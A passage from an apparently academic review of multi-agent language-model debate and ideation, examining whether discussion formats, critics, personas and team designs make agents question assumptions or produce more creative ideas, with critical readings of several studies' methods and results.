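In the debates of Nguyen and colleagues, each agent rewrites a complete answer to the same prompt in every round. If the answers become more alike, the agents' ideas probably have too. In the debates of Chen and colleagues, the agents contribute to a conversation, and a full proposal appears only at the end. Their contributions can become more varied even while all the agents work on one idea. In a discussion of street trees, one agent might ask how deep to dig, another might worry about the cost of laboratory tests, and a third might suggest measuring in winter. These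 texts would differ more than three opening proposals for soil surveys would, even though all three agents now support the same survey.

Chen and colleagues interpret their result similarly. As the discussion goes on, the group's average position moves less and less while the contributions spread out around it, which they take to mean that agents agree on a direction and then fill in details. On that reading, the agents converge on a plan and say increasingly different things about it, so the two studies are compatible. The opinions in the study by Fadel and colleagues also fit this reading, since each agent's stance score records only which side it takes, not the topics it brings up.

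The difference in procedure could also matter. Nguyen and colleagues told agents to merge the ideas they read, and in most of their debates all agents wrote at once, whereas Chen and colleagues had theirs take turns. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have every agent in a turn-taking discussion privately write its own full proposal after each round. If those proposals also became more different from one another, the studies would really conflict, and the procedure would be the likely cause.

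## Whether criticism makes agents question an assumption

If agents settle on a direction early and then fill in the details, as Chen and colleagues suggest, they may improve a plan through criticism without questioning its assumptions. In the street-tree debate, for example, a critic might object to agent A's soil survey because soil can harden after a tree dies, so hard soil around dead trees may not have killed them. A would then measure the soil at planting and follow the young trees for several years. This would be a much better study, but A would still be assuming that something killed the trees.

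Another critic might ask how the council knows that the trees died. Its records might list every tree removed within ten years of planting as having died young, though some may have been healthy when workers cut them down to repair a pavement or lay a cable. An agent that stops assuming the trees died can propose comparing removal dates with permits for street works, an idea that no improvement to the soil survey would lead to.

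Challenging an assumption means naming a premise that the group relies on, dropping or replacing it, and reaching ideas that it had excluded. An agent can stop after the first step, for instance by listing the premise as a limitation and carrying on with the soil survey. A test also has to specify the premise in advance, because an agent can drop one premise and keep another. Agent C's watering study dropped the premise that the cause lies in the soil or the tree, but kept the premise that the trees died of something.

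An idea can be surprising without challenging any assumption. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo as exploratory creativity because it followed the rules, whereas transformational creativity, in Boden's sense, would have changed them.

Some builders of research systems assign one agent to question assumptions. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), an "Innovator" proposes hypotheses that challenge conventional assumptions, while a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a skeptic agent that identifies hidden assumptions. *Multi-Persona Debate System for Automated Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that structured debate can "unveil unstated assumptions".

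Ma and colleagues give their agents insights from related papers, including the assumptions behind a line of research. On 100 topics in language processing, two language-model judges gave the resulting proposals a higher average score than proposals from three other systems. The average score doesn't show whether any proposal dropped one of those assumptions.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

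Psychologists have studied whether a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a group's view, can make the group think differently. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), a first-person account of research by Charlan Nemeth's team, describes two experiments that compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters.

In the first study, groups of four used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant then read scripted messages in which two members agreed with her and a third either agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for one as a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. Participants who faced sincere dissent afterwards listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate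 produced more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted objections in every condition. Depending on the condition, participants knew that the devil's advocate believed her assigned position, knew that she believed the opposite, or didn't know what she believed. What they knew about her beliefs made no significant difference. Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions afterwards, and it was more effective than even the devil's advocate known to believe her assigned position.

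Nemeth's explanation, which she repeats in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is playing a part. The experiments show that sincere dissent widened people's thinking, but not that anyone dropped an assumption, since people can think of more solutions while keeping the same assumptions.

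Research on planning groups comes closer to measuring assumptions. It compares devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, which, as Cosier notes, requires the critic to specify an alternative course of action. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced higher-quality assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. This suggests that a critic can be useful without having a rival plan. It doesn't contradict Nemeth and colleagues, because both methods assign the dissent.

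An agent told to disagree resembles a devil's advocate, since its objections come from its instructions. But unlike the responses of Nemeth's participants, a language model's output depends only on its parameters, the text it is given and chance. If a listening agent is given the same transcript, with no mention of an assigned role, the probability of each possible reply is the same whether or not the critic was told to object.

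The human result therefore applies to agents only if the role is visible or if assigned critics write different objections. A name such as "Contrarian" in the transcript could make the role visible, and Choi, Zhu and Li found that labels can strongly affect whether an agent concedes. An experimenter could test this by showing agents the same objection with and without a note that its writer had been told to disagree.

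Language models have also played devil's advocate to people. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o send counterarguments to twelve groups of four after about every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7. The experiment measured how people felt about the discussion, not whether they changed an assumption.

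### Agents can disagree without changing their minds

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) distinguished the disagreement agents express from changes in their positions. Groups of two or three agents, using recent models, debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues. Before each reply, Qian told the agent to seek common ground, told it to stress-test the other position, or gave it no instruction about tone. The agent then reported privately how far it agreed with the message and what its own answer now was.

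Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 10% to 19% under the hostile one. A separate model given only the text mostly confirmed these reports. Yet in the two-agent debates, agents changed their answer on only 4% to 5% of turns. Across all the groups, agents' final answers matched their first ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Qian did not count a change as an improvement, because the questions have no right answer.

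In one exchange, criticism made an agent give up two assumptions but did not lead it to a new idea. Both agents completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. One of them, under the hostile instruction, accepted the other's conclusion but disputed its claims that everybody is suited to university and that people have a basic right to attend one. The other agent conceded both points and rewrote its reasoning, but kept its answer. It had to choose from a fixed list of answers, so it could not offer a new one.

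Qian also measured how strongly two of the models endorsed their earlier reasoning after reading either an objection or neutral filler of about the same length. When the objection expressed disagreement, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, a shift that counting only changed answers would miss. The other model's rating rarely changed.

Voicing an objection is therefore only part of what a group needs. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. When an agent's private answer differs from the majority's, it states the majority's answer with probability $c$, and in that case adopts it privately with probability $a$. Agents that speak their minds may reconsider after seeing others disagree. Let $\gamma$ be the net rate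 at which this moves them towards the right answer. A small minority that is right can then grow only if

$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, for example, the minority grows only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models, on a task that agents can solve only by pooling their private clues. Reasoning models hid disagreement less often, but they privately adopted the majority's answer so readily that the threshold fell below even their lower rate of hiding. Switching off reasoning made discussion more useful.

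In the model, if every agent starts with the same wrong answer, none of them sees any disagreement, so none reconsiders and the answer never changes. The same may happen with a premise that a whole field takes for granted, especially when the agents are copies of one language model. This is the best argument for assigning a critic, because the instruction to disagree can produce an objection that no agent would otherwise raise. But the instruction doesn't tell the critic which premise to question, so it may object to something else, such as the sample size.

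### Three tests of fixed thinking

Several studies have tried to free models from fixed ways of thinking. Psychologists call the habit of approaching problems in a familiar way "mental set", and the pull of familiar ideas "fixation". *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the debate method that Moon and colleagues later used as a comparison. The method assigns each agent a different way of solving problems. On competition maths, one agent reasoned step by step, another first identified the general principles involved, and a third wrote a computer program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these problems and on graduate-level science questions.

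| Method | GPT-4o-mini, maths | Llama 3 70B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, science | Llama 3 70B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, step by step | 67.3 | 41.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Three separate answers, vote | 68.6 | 43.9 | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| Debate, all step by step | 70.6 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 38.6 |
| Debate, different methods | 71.1 | 45.7 | 41.9 | 41.1 |

On the 700 maths problems, varying the methods produced four more correct answers than step-by-step debate with GPT-4o-mini and one more with Llama. Llama did slightly better still when all three agents wrote programs. Liang and colleagues' set-up, in which an affirmative side debates a negative side, scored 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini, lower than a single agent.

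These tasks could not reveal a change in the kind of assumption at issue here. An agent that switches from algebra to writing a program changes its method, but the problem's premises and single right answer stay the same. The agent might also drop a mistaken premise of its own, but the scores measure only whether its answer was right.

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to stop medical agents from agreeing too soon. Their "Catfish Agent" watches the discussion for weak reasoning and overlooked diagnoses, then objects more or less forcefully depending on how quickly the others have agreed. GPT-4o agents did not discuss 21 of 34 medium-difficulty questions without it, compared with 6 of 35 when it was present. Accuracy on the full set of hard exam questions rose from 36% to 50% with the agent, or to 45% when it did not adjust its tone.

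In one case, a woman had diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. A team had narrowed ten treatments to two, both of which replaced one of her drugs with a newer drug that protects the kidneys. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that neither dealt directly with her blood pressure and suggested adding a drug that would. The team switched to that treatment.

The test could show that a team had dropped a mistaken belief about a patient if doing so changed the team's answer. But every possible answer was already listed, so the test could not show a team reaching an idea that its premises had excluded. The Catfish Agent also recommends its own answer, so some of the improvement may come from an additional opinion rather than from the other agents rethinking theirs.

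*IDEAFix* tested single models, without debate, on open-ended tasks such as designing an irrigation system, which leave room for ideas that break a premise. It compared 25 prompts, some based on established creativity methods and others written for language models. One strategy had the model list ideas, sort them into categories and then look for ideas outside those categories. Short prompts that asked for ideas outside conventional categories, or for wild and even absurd ones, produced more novelty than several elaborate methods.

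The researchers measured an idea's novelty by its embedding distance from the ideas that the same models gave in response to plain prompts. That measure can't identify a changed premise. In the street-tree example, a model told to avoid soil, nurseries and watering might suggest insects. The idea would belong to a new category but still assume that something killed the trees. To use these tasks as a test of assumptions, the researchers would have to state the premise behind the usual ideas and check whether each new idea still relies on it.

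No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether debate makes agents drop an assumption. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) calls transformational creativity an understudied facet of creativity testing. The claim about assumptions is more modest, and testing it directly seems feasible. Experts could choose problems for which most proposals share a known premise and at least one good proposal breaks it. Raters who didn't know how each proposal was produced would judge whether it depended on the premise and whether it was good. The experimenter would compare debates against the same number of separate answers, and against a single agent told to list its premises and drop one. The transcripts would show whether an agent gave up the premise after another agent criticised it.

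### Changing the rules on purpose

A system can also search for premises to change without any debate. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, turn each of Boden's three kinds of creativity into a procedure for a language model. They divide what a problem takes for granted into fixed requirements $H$ and changeable rules or assumptions $R$. The possible solutions to a problem $P$ are then

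$$S(P,H,R) = \{\, s : s \text{ addresses } P \text{ and satisfies } H \text{ and } R \,\}$$

Fault-finding replaces a solution $s$ with a better one from the same set. The rule-changing procedure replaces the rules $R$ with new rules $R'$ and then looks for a solution in $S(P,H,R')$. It keeps a rule change only if the original task and its main difficulty remain and the new rules allow a meaningfully different set of solutions. In the street-tree example, $H$ might require a study that the council can afford, while $R$ contains the premise that something killed the trees. Removing this premise from $R$ adds the study of street works to the set. Dropping the council's budget would not count as a rule change, because the budget belongs to $H$.

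Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani tested the procedures on three design problems, and GPT-4o produced ten solutions per method for each problem. Changing the rules gave the strongest results on controlling traffic over a one-lane bridge and reducing peak electricity demand. Borrowing a mechanism from another field did relatively better on bringing social groups together. The creativity score averaged novelty and usefulness, so it doesn't directly measure whether a solution broke a rule.

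On 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, the procedure that kept the rules fixed did best. With the open model Qwen3-14B, it won 32.7% of its pairwise comparisons, compared with 25.5% for the next best of seven methods. The scoring favoured hypotheses that were well grounded in the background material, which may disadvantage those that change a premise. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani also found that the model sometimes identified a meaningful rule change but then wrote a final hypothesis that didn't carry through its consequences. Having the model reason explicitly about those consequences substantially improved the failed cases.

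Debate has no step that guarantees a change of premise. A critic reads a finished proposal and can respond to whatever seems weakest, whereas the rule-changing procedure has to produce $R'$ before it produces a solution. However, that procedure relies on a single model to recognise its own assumptions, and the model can't replace a premise it never identifies. Agents with different knowledge might identify more assumptions. A designer could combine the two methods by having agents criticise one another's lists of assumptions before anyone writes a proposal. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani did not compare their procedures with debate, so it isn't known which changes premises more often.

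### Could such agents be transformational at all?

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) argues that present agents can't reach transformational creativity, however well they combine and explore ideas. An agent chooses each action by predicting a likely continuation of its text, so it follows a field's patterns rather than breaking them. The tools developers give it also reflect how people currently understand the field. Some agents can write their own tools, but they do so by the same kind of prediction.

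Franceschelli and Musolesi add that agents interpolate between known examples or extrapolate beyond them, while transformational creativity requires "hyperpolation", which means going outside the dimensions along which the examples vary. If all the known examples lie on a line, extrapolation gives a point further along the line, while hyperpolation gives a point off it.

Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument assumes that likely text expresses familiar ideas, but what is likely depends on the prompt. For example, once a prompt states that some of the trees were healthy when workers removed them, a study of street works becomes a likely continuation. Writing down the denial of Euclid's parallel axiom is also easy. The geometers' achievement was to take the denial seriously and work out a consistent geometry from it. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that further training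 has pushed away from human patterns, and training that rewards successful results could have that effect. Their argument gives a reason to expect agents to stay within familiar premises by default, but it doesn't show that they must.

The open conjectures that AI systems proved in autumn 2026 don't settle the dispute, because Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that models can prove new theorems from established premises. They cite a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, which they regard as extrapolation. They would look for something like a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry, though they doubt that anyone can design a systematic test for such things. A proof could still be evidence against their view if it introduced concepts that changed which questions mathematicians can ask. It would support the case for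 debate only if the record of the work also showed that an exchange between agents supplied the decisive step.

Questioning what a field takes for granted is less demanding than changing its rules. For example, a counterexample to a conjecture that most mathematicians believe overturns an assumption of the field while obeying every axiom. So Shahhosseini and colleagues could be right that debating agents may challenge entrenched assumptions, even if Franceschelli and Musolesi are right that such agents can't be transformational.

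## Which forms of discussion produce ideas rated more creative

A discussion may produce a better idea than any of its agents would have had alone, even if it overturns none of their assumptions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with human raters in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*. They collected 4,541 ideas from teams of agents, 341 from human teams and 179 from single agents, and varied how the agents talked to one another.

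### Agent teams against human teams

Every team worked on the same six problems. Two were social (plastic waste and unequal education), two came from business (fragile supply chains and staff who leave), and two were invented so that the models were unlikely to have seen answers in training. The invented problems were a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry" and a discovery that singing in the shower for at least twenty minutes is good for health. Each team had to agree on one idea that was novel and useful.

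The 462 human volunteers, just over half of them students, worked in teams of three or six and had up to 12 minutes per problem. The agent teams also had three or six members. They ran on GPT-4.1, on the reasoning model o3 at low or high reasoning effort, or on a mix of o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Five trained raters scored each idea's novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. Hu and colleagues rescaled the scores on each problem from 0 for the lowest-rated idea to 1 for the highest, then multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score. Agent teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. This gap is 1.5 times the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's $d$ = 1.50), which is very large for a study of this kind. It came from novelty, where agents scored 0.532 and people 0.309. The two were nearly equal on usefulness, at 0.583 and 0.569. Agent teams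 led on all six problems.

The results are more mixed for the best ideas. Hu and colleagues listed the ten top-rated ideas for each problem, for a total of 60 places each for creativity, novelty and usefulness. Human teams supplied only 7% of all the ideas, so their proportional share would have been about four places on each measure. They took 12 for novelty and 15 for usefulness, but none for creativity, because none of their ideas scored high enough on both novelty and usefulness.

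Hu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between novelty and usefulness that agent teams largely overcome. Their averages suggest that agents face it too. For novelty $N$ and usefulness $U$, the average of the product is

$$\overline{NU} = \bar N\,\bar U + \mathrm{cov}(N,U)$$

where the covariance is negative if novel ideas tend to be less useful. For people, 0.151 is 0.025 less than the product of the two averages. For agents, 0.297 is 0.013 less. Dividing by the spread of the scores gives correlations of about −0.6 for people and −0.5 for agents. The trade-off is nearly as strong among agents, but they start from a higher level of novelty.

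Two aspects of the study's design may have favoured the agents. First, people had only twelve minutes to understand a problem, discuss it and settle on an answer, whereas an agent team could take 30 turns or more, each a fully written proposal. Second, GPT-4.1 paraphrased every idea in under 100 words of plain language before the rating. This stopped raters from recognising machine prose, but the prompt also told GPT-4.1 to add nothing, so ideas that human teams had only sketched still lacked detail. Many of the top-rated agent ideas combine several features, and raters may have rewarded this detail as well as the idea itself. For example, the best answer to the "sorry" pandemic combined a neck band that vibrates when the wearer is about to say the word, a gesture that replaces it, and keyboards that swap in a similar-sounding word.

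### Five formats

Hu and colleagues compared five formats to see which kind of discussion helps. In the simplest, the agents propose ideas without discussion, every agent rates all of them from 1 to 10, and the idea with the highest average wins. In open discussion, the agents brainstorm freely for a fixed number of turns, and then a randomly chosen agent writes up the conversation as one idea.

Instructed discussion is closer to debate. The team always has one current idea. On its turn, each agent must accept the idea, propose a major revision or replace it, and must give a reason for any change. The discussion ends when every agent accepts the idea or the turns run out.

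In iterative refinement, one agent tries to propose an idea more creative than the existing ones. All the agents then rate the new idea, the current one and a few recent ones, and the highest-rated becomes the current idea. The team can therefore return to an earlier idea if it rates a newer one lower. The team stops once the same idea has won several rounds in a row. Progressive improvement works on the two parts of creativity, novelty and usefulness, one at a time. Each agent writes five radically novel ideas, the team keeps the ones it rates most novel, and the agents then make those more useful.

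The table gives the average scores for teams of three agents with different personas, along with single agents for comparison.

| Format | GPT-4.1, novelty | GPT-4.1, usefulness | GPT-4.1, creativity | o3 low, creativity | o3 high, creativity | Mixed models, creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.313 | 0.674 | 0.212 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| Open | 0.342 | 0.658 | 0.224 | 0.307 | 0.329 | 0.283 |
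| Instructed | 0.486 | 0.586 | 0.277 | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.295 |
| Progressive | 0.483 | 0.620 | 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.308 |
| Iterative | 0.613 | 0.528 | 0.308 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.309 |
| Single agent | – | – | 0.253 | 0.289 | 0.306 | – |

The format of discussion made a large difference for GPT-4.1. Without discussion, its ideas were about as novel as those of human teams. Free conversation added almost nothing, but iterative refinement nearly doubled the ideas' novelty and raised their creativity score from 0.212 to 0.308, though it made them somewhat less useful.

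Iterative refinement, the format that worked best for GPT-4.1, involves hardly any debate. Agents repeatedly propose and rate ideas, with an instruction to beat the existing ones, but no agent has to criticise an idea or answer an objection. Instructed discussion, in which agents give reasons for changing one another's ideas, came third of the five formats.

The discussion format barely affected the creativity of o3's teams, which varied by 0.038 at low effort and 0.023 at high effort, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model already does some of the work of a discussion in its internal text. This is plausible, but GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in more than reasoning, and o3 gave similar results at both effort settings.

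The ideas also changed considerably, even though the creativity scores stayed flat. At high effort, o3's novelty rose from 0.465 in open discussion to 0.673 in progressive improvement, while its usefulness fell from 0.711 to 0.491. These changes almost cancel out when the two scores are multiplied, so the creativity score is nearly the same in both formats. The choice of format for o3 therefore still matters to someone who wants startling ideas and can repair them later.

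Mixed-model teams scored highest for creativity without discussion, and open discussion made their ideas significantly less creative. Using different models may still widen the range of ideas, as Chen and colleagues found, without making each idea better.

### How much of the gain comes from the team?

Single agents achieve most of the agent teams' lead over human teams without teamwork. A single o3 agent at high effort scored 0.306, slightly above the average for all agent teams. A single GPT-4.1 agent beat the human teams by 0.102, and the best GPT-4.1 team scored only 0.045 higher than the single agent.

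Hu and colleagues report that teams beat single agents with all three models they tested both as teams and as single agents. But they compared the single agent with each model's best team format, chosen after the results were in. The best of several formats tends to owe part of its score to luck, and for o3 at high effort the difference was only just significant ($p$ = 0.04). Comparing the single agent with an average team would have been a stricter test. With GPT-4.1, the single agent scored higher than both the teams that didn't discuss and the teams that discussed freely. The single-agent averages rest on only 30 ideas per model, so the gap with the teams that didn't discuss is borderline, and the gap with the teams that discussed freely could be due to chance.

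Surprisingly, teams that propose several ideas and pick the best do worse than one agent with one idea. This may be because of how the agents rate ideas. If GPT-4.1 rates sensible ideas highest, a vote among copies of it will discard the unusual ones, which is consistent with these teams' low novelty (0.313). The personas may also have contributed, since they made GPT-4.1's ideas less novel in other comparisons.

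With o3, proposing ideas and picking among them worked well even without discussion. At low effort, a team that did this scored 0.331, compared with 0.289 for a single agent and 0.345 for the best format. The team therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the best format's gain over a single agent. At high effort, the share was roughly two fifths.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether agents should write alone first, as in the nominal group technique. Among teams that held no discussion, those whose agents wrote independently scored 0.033 lower than those whose agents could see earlier ideas. The agents that saw earlier ideas also had instructions to propose something different, which the others couldn't follow, so knowing what to avoid may have helped more than any inspiration from the other agents. Working apart helped in the human studies, but those studies counted how many ideas people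 had, whereas this one rated the single idea that the team chose.

More text could also explain higher scores, because a format that runs longer gives the model more chances to find a good idea. Hu and colleagues checked this by adding the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) to their statistical model. This didn't change the gaps between formats. The check covers only teams that held a discussion, so it can't show what a single agent would have done with as many attempts as a team. A single agent could carry out every step of iterative refinement by itself.

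### What the path of a conversation predicts

Hu and colleagues also computed an embedding of every conversation turn and treated each conversation as a path through these points. They measured nine features of 3,574 agent conversations and 308 human ones to see which features were associated with creative final ideas.

Global coherence, the average cosine similarity between each turn and the mean of all the turns, had the clearest association with creativity scores. It is high when the conversation stays on one theme. Among conversations about the same problem, a one-standard-deviation increase in global coherence was associated with a creativity score 0.40 standard deviations lower for agents and 0.46 lower for people. For example, one GPT-4.1 team working on plastic waste moved from paying people in credits for their waste to digital tokens, then to DNA tags in packaging, then to floating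 gardens whose plants and microbes consume plastic, and its idea scored 0.551. Another GPT-4.1 team working on the same problem turned a recycling hub into a city contest and then kept enlarging the contest, and its idea scored 0.090.

The two groups otherwise differed. Human teams did better when each turn followed closely from the last and the conversation often changed direction. Agent teams did better when some turns lay much further from the centre than others but the overall path stayed short, a pattern Hu and colleagues call "efficient exploration".

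Much of the pattern for agents comes from differences between models and formats. When the analysis controls for both, the coefficient for global coherence shrinks from −0.40 to −0.12, and the one for spread falls from 0.23 to 0.03 and is no longer significant. Short paths keep a small advantage. Models and formats that produce wide-ranging conversations also produce more creative ideas, but among teams with the same model and format, how widely a conversation ranges is only weakly related to how creative the resulting ideas are.

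The nine features alone account for 8.6% of the variation in the agents' creativity scores. Hu and colleagues sometimes attribute 32.6% to the features, but that figure also includes the effects of the problem, the model and the format. The paths are also imperfect records of exploration. A turn consisting only of "Agree: No changes needed" still counts as a point on the path, so a switch between a proposal and this phrase adds distance without adding an idea.

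Hu and colleagues propose that developers measure the paths of a few trial conversations and then choose a format to correct any problems they find. For example, developers could use iterative refinement for a model that stays on one theme. But nobody has yet changed a conversation's path while keeping its format the same, so it isn't known whether a wider path would make the idea more creative.

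### Personas, team size, leaders and experts

Several features that designers often vary, including personas, made little difference to creativity. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.269 without personas, 0.267 when each agent had a different persona and 0.258 when all had the same one. Hu and colleagues had based the personas on real participants in the human teams. When the personas differed, novelty fell from 0.541 to 0.480 and usefulness rose from 0.534 to 0.585. This may be because agents playing ordinary people propose ideas that such people would find practical.

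This is consistent with what Deng and colleagues found, which is that ordinary personas widened the range of first ideas. Personas can make ideas more varied without making any one of them more creative.

Teams of six did not produce more creative ideas than teams of three. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.271 for creativity with six agents and 0.280 with three, and human teams scored 0.142 and 0.155. Neither difference is significant. The larger GPT-4.1 teams had more novel but less useful ideas, while human teams showed roughly the reverse pattern. Neither doubling the length of the discussion nor giving agents a pool of spare ideas had an effect. Letting the agent most eager to speak go next lowered creativity slightly.

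Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025) viewed team design more favourably in *Beyond Brainstorming*, an earlier study with much the same set-up as their *Diversity Collapse* experiments. Two language models, Qwen3-32B and o1-mini, did nearly all the judging. The table shows the average scores they gave for overall quality, out of 10.

| Who wrote the proposal | Judged by Qwen3-32B | Judged by o1-mini |
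|---|---|---|
| One agent, reflecting alone | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Three first-year doctoral students | 7.73 | 7.56 |
| Three agents without a leader | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| A senior, a mid-career and a junior researcher | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| An AI researcher, a biologist and a doctor | 8.52 | 8.09 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that discussion beats solitary work, that a leader significantly improves a team, and that a team without expertise gains nothing from discussion. But the improvement they cite for leaders, 0.57 points in Qwen3-32B's ratings, is relative to a single agent. Relative to a team without a leader, the improvement is 0.11 points in Qwen3-32B's ratings and 0.02 in o1-mini's.

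The other two conclusions may reflect the prompts. Chen and colleagues told the solitary agent that its knowledge was limited and asked for a focused proposal that showed the "natural limitations of individual reflection". Every section had to acknowledge what working alone might have missed. The students were again told not to write beyond their level. They told the leaderless team that its knowledge was "more comprehensive" and that collaboration can produce more innovative ideas. The senior expert had to add at least one truly novel concept that the discussion had missed.

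The two set-ups with instructions to be modest received almost the same score, and every other set-up scored higher. One would therefore expect these scores if the agents followed their instructions and discussion made no difference. Testing the effect of discussion would require giving the solitary agent the senior expert's prompt.

Two graduate students with AI research experience confirmed one of the comparisons. They read 40 pairs of proposals without being told which came from a team, and preferred the team's in 35. The same instructions weaken this result too. A solitary agent that followed its prompt would have mentioned that debate with others could refine its idea, and a team's proposal would have referred to points made by "Participant 2", so readers could have guessed the source of many proposals. The solitary proposals were also less ambitious by design.

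*Beyond Brainstorming* found that team size made little difference, consistent with the null result for GPT-4.1. With eight rounds, o1-mini gave teams of three, four and five agents scores of 8.09, 8.10 and 8.09. More rounds raised novelty a little but, here too, made the ideas less practical. Going from five rounds to twelve raised a three-agent team's novelty score from 7.90 to 8.27 and lowered its workability score from 7.70 to 7.59.

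### Building on ideas or criticising them

Two smaller studies help separate the effect of building on an idea from the effect of criticising it. *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares three methods that people use in groups. In brainwriting, each person writes down ideas and passes the sheet to the next person, who adds to them. In the Disney method, people consider an idea as dreamers, then as realists, then as critics. In the Double Diamond, a design method, people widen and then narrow their search twice, first to choose the problem and then to solve it.

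Four separate agents carried out each method, and so did a single model playing all the roles. Five models rated the results, and no humans did. Brainwriting with four agents scored highest on originality, and a single model simulating it achieved about 70% of the gain. The other two methods brought no significant improvement, and usefulness did not differ significantly between any conditions.

The experiment was small. Its 600 ratings cover one output for each combination of eight conditions, three models and five tasks, or 15 outputs per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the Disney method or the Double Diamond. Progressive improvement, which also separates widening the range of ideas from narrowing it, clearly helped GPT-4.1 when people did the rating. But brainwriting and iterative refinement may both have done well because each step has to produce an idea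 in view of the earlier ones, and no step consists only of finding fault.

Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied criticism in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*. GPT-4o-mini proposed research ideas on seven topics in AI, criticised them and revised them. The researchers varied the number of critics, the number of rounds, and whether the critic or the proposer was a specialist in a field such as physics or psychology. They generated 7,000 ideas. In most set-ups the critic was the same model with the same persona as the proposer, so "several critics" means several critiques by one model.

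To measure range, Ueda and colleagues removed ideas whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with another idea's and counted the rest. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of ideas, one from each new set-up and one from the simplest set-up, which used one critique and one revision. The score was the share of top-ranked ideas that came from the new set-up, so 0.50 means no difference.

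| Set-up | Share of ideas left | Share of the top 10 | Share of the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.69 | – | – |
| One critique, one revision | 0.77 | – | – |
| Three critiques at once | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Three rounds | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Four rounds | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Specialist critic | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Specialist proposer | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Repeated criticism reduced the number of near-duplicates but did not clearly improve the ideas. The highest figure for quality, 0.55 with a specialist critic, is based on only 70 places in the rankings, ten for each topic, so chance alone would often move it by 0.06. Ueda and colleagues conclude that more varied critics make proposals more feasible, but GPT-4 only chose the better idea in each pair and did not score feasibility separately. The study had no human raters, which Ueda and colleagues name as a limitation.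 This matters because people and model judges can disagree about discussion formats, as they did in Lu and colleagues' creativity tests.

The critics' instructions may explain why quality hardly changed. The critics were told to point out missing details, such as data sets, measures and example prompts, and anything a student could not finish in two months. A critic that follows these instructions will not question the central idea. The same instructions could account for some of the greater variety, since the texts of two similar ideas become less alike once each has its own data sets and examples.

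Even so, the range grew with every added round, whereas in the debates of Nguyen and colleagues it shrank. This may be because the proposer here read only comments on its own ideas and had no rival answers to merge with them, so separate runs did not converge on a common answer. A designer who wants the benefits of criticism without the convergence could show agents the objections to their own plans but hide other agents' plans.

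The human ratings that Hu and colleagues collected can't show whether the more creative formats also produce a narrower range of ideas across runs. The raters judged an idea's originality relative to the other solutions, so heavy repetition may have lowered some scores. But iterative refinement could raise every team's score and still lead most teams to the same kind of gadget. The data are public and include roughly ten or more final ideas per problem for each GPT-4.1 format, so a researcher could compare the Vendi scores of equal-sized sets without running new discussions.

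## Whether a single model does as well with the same instructions

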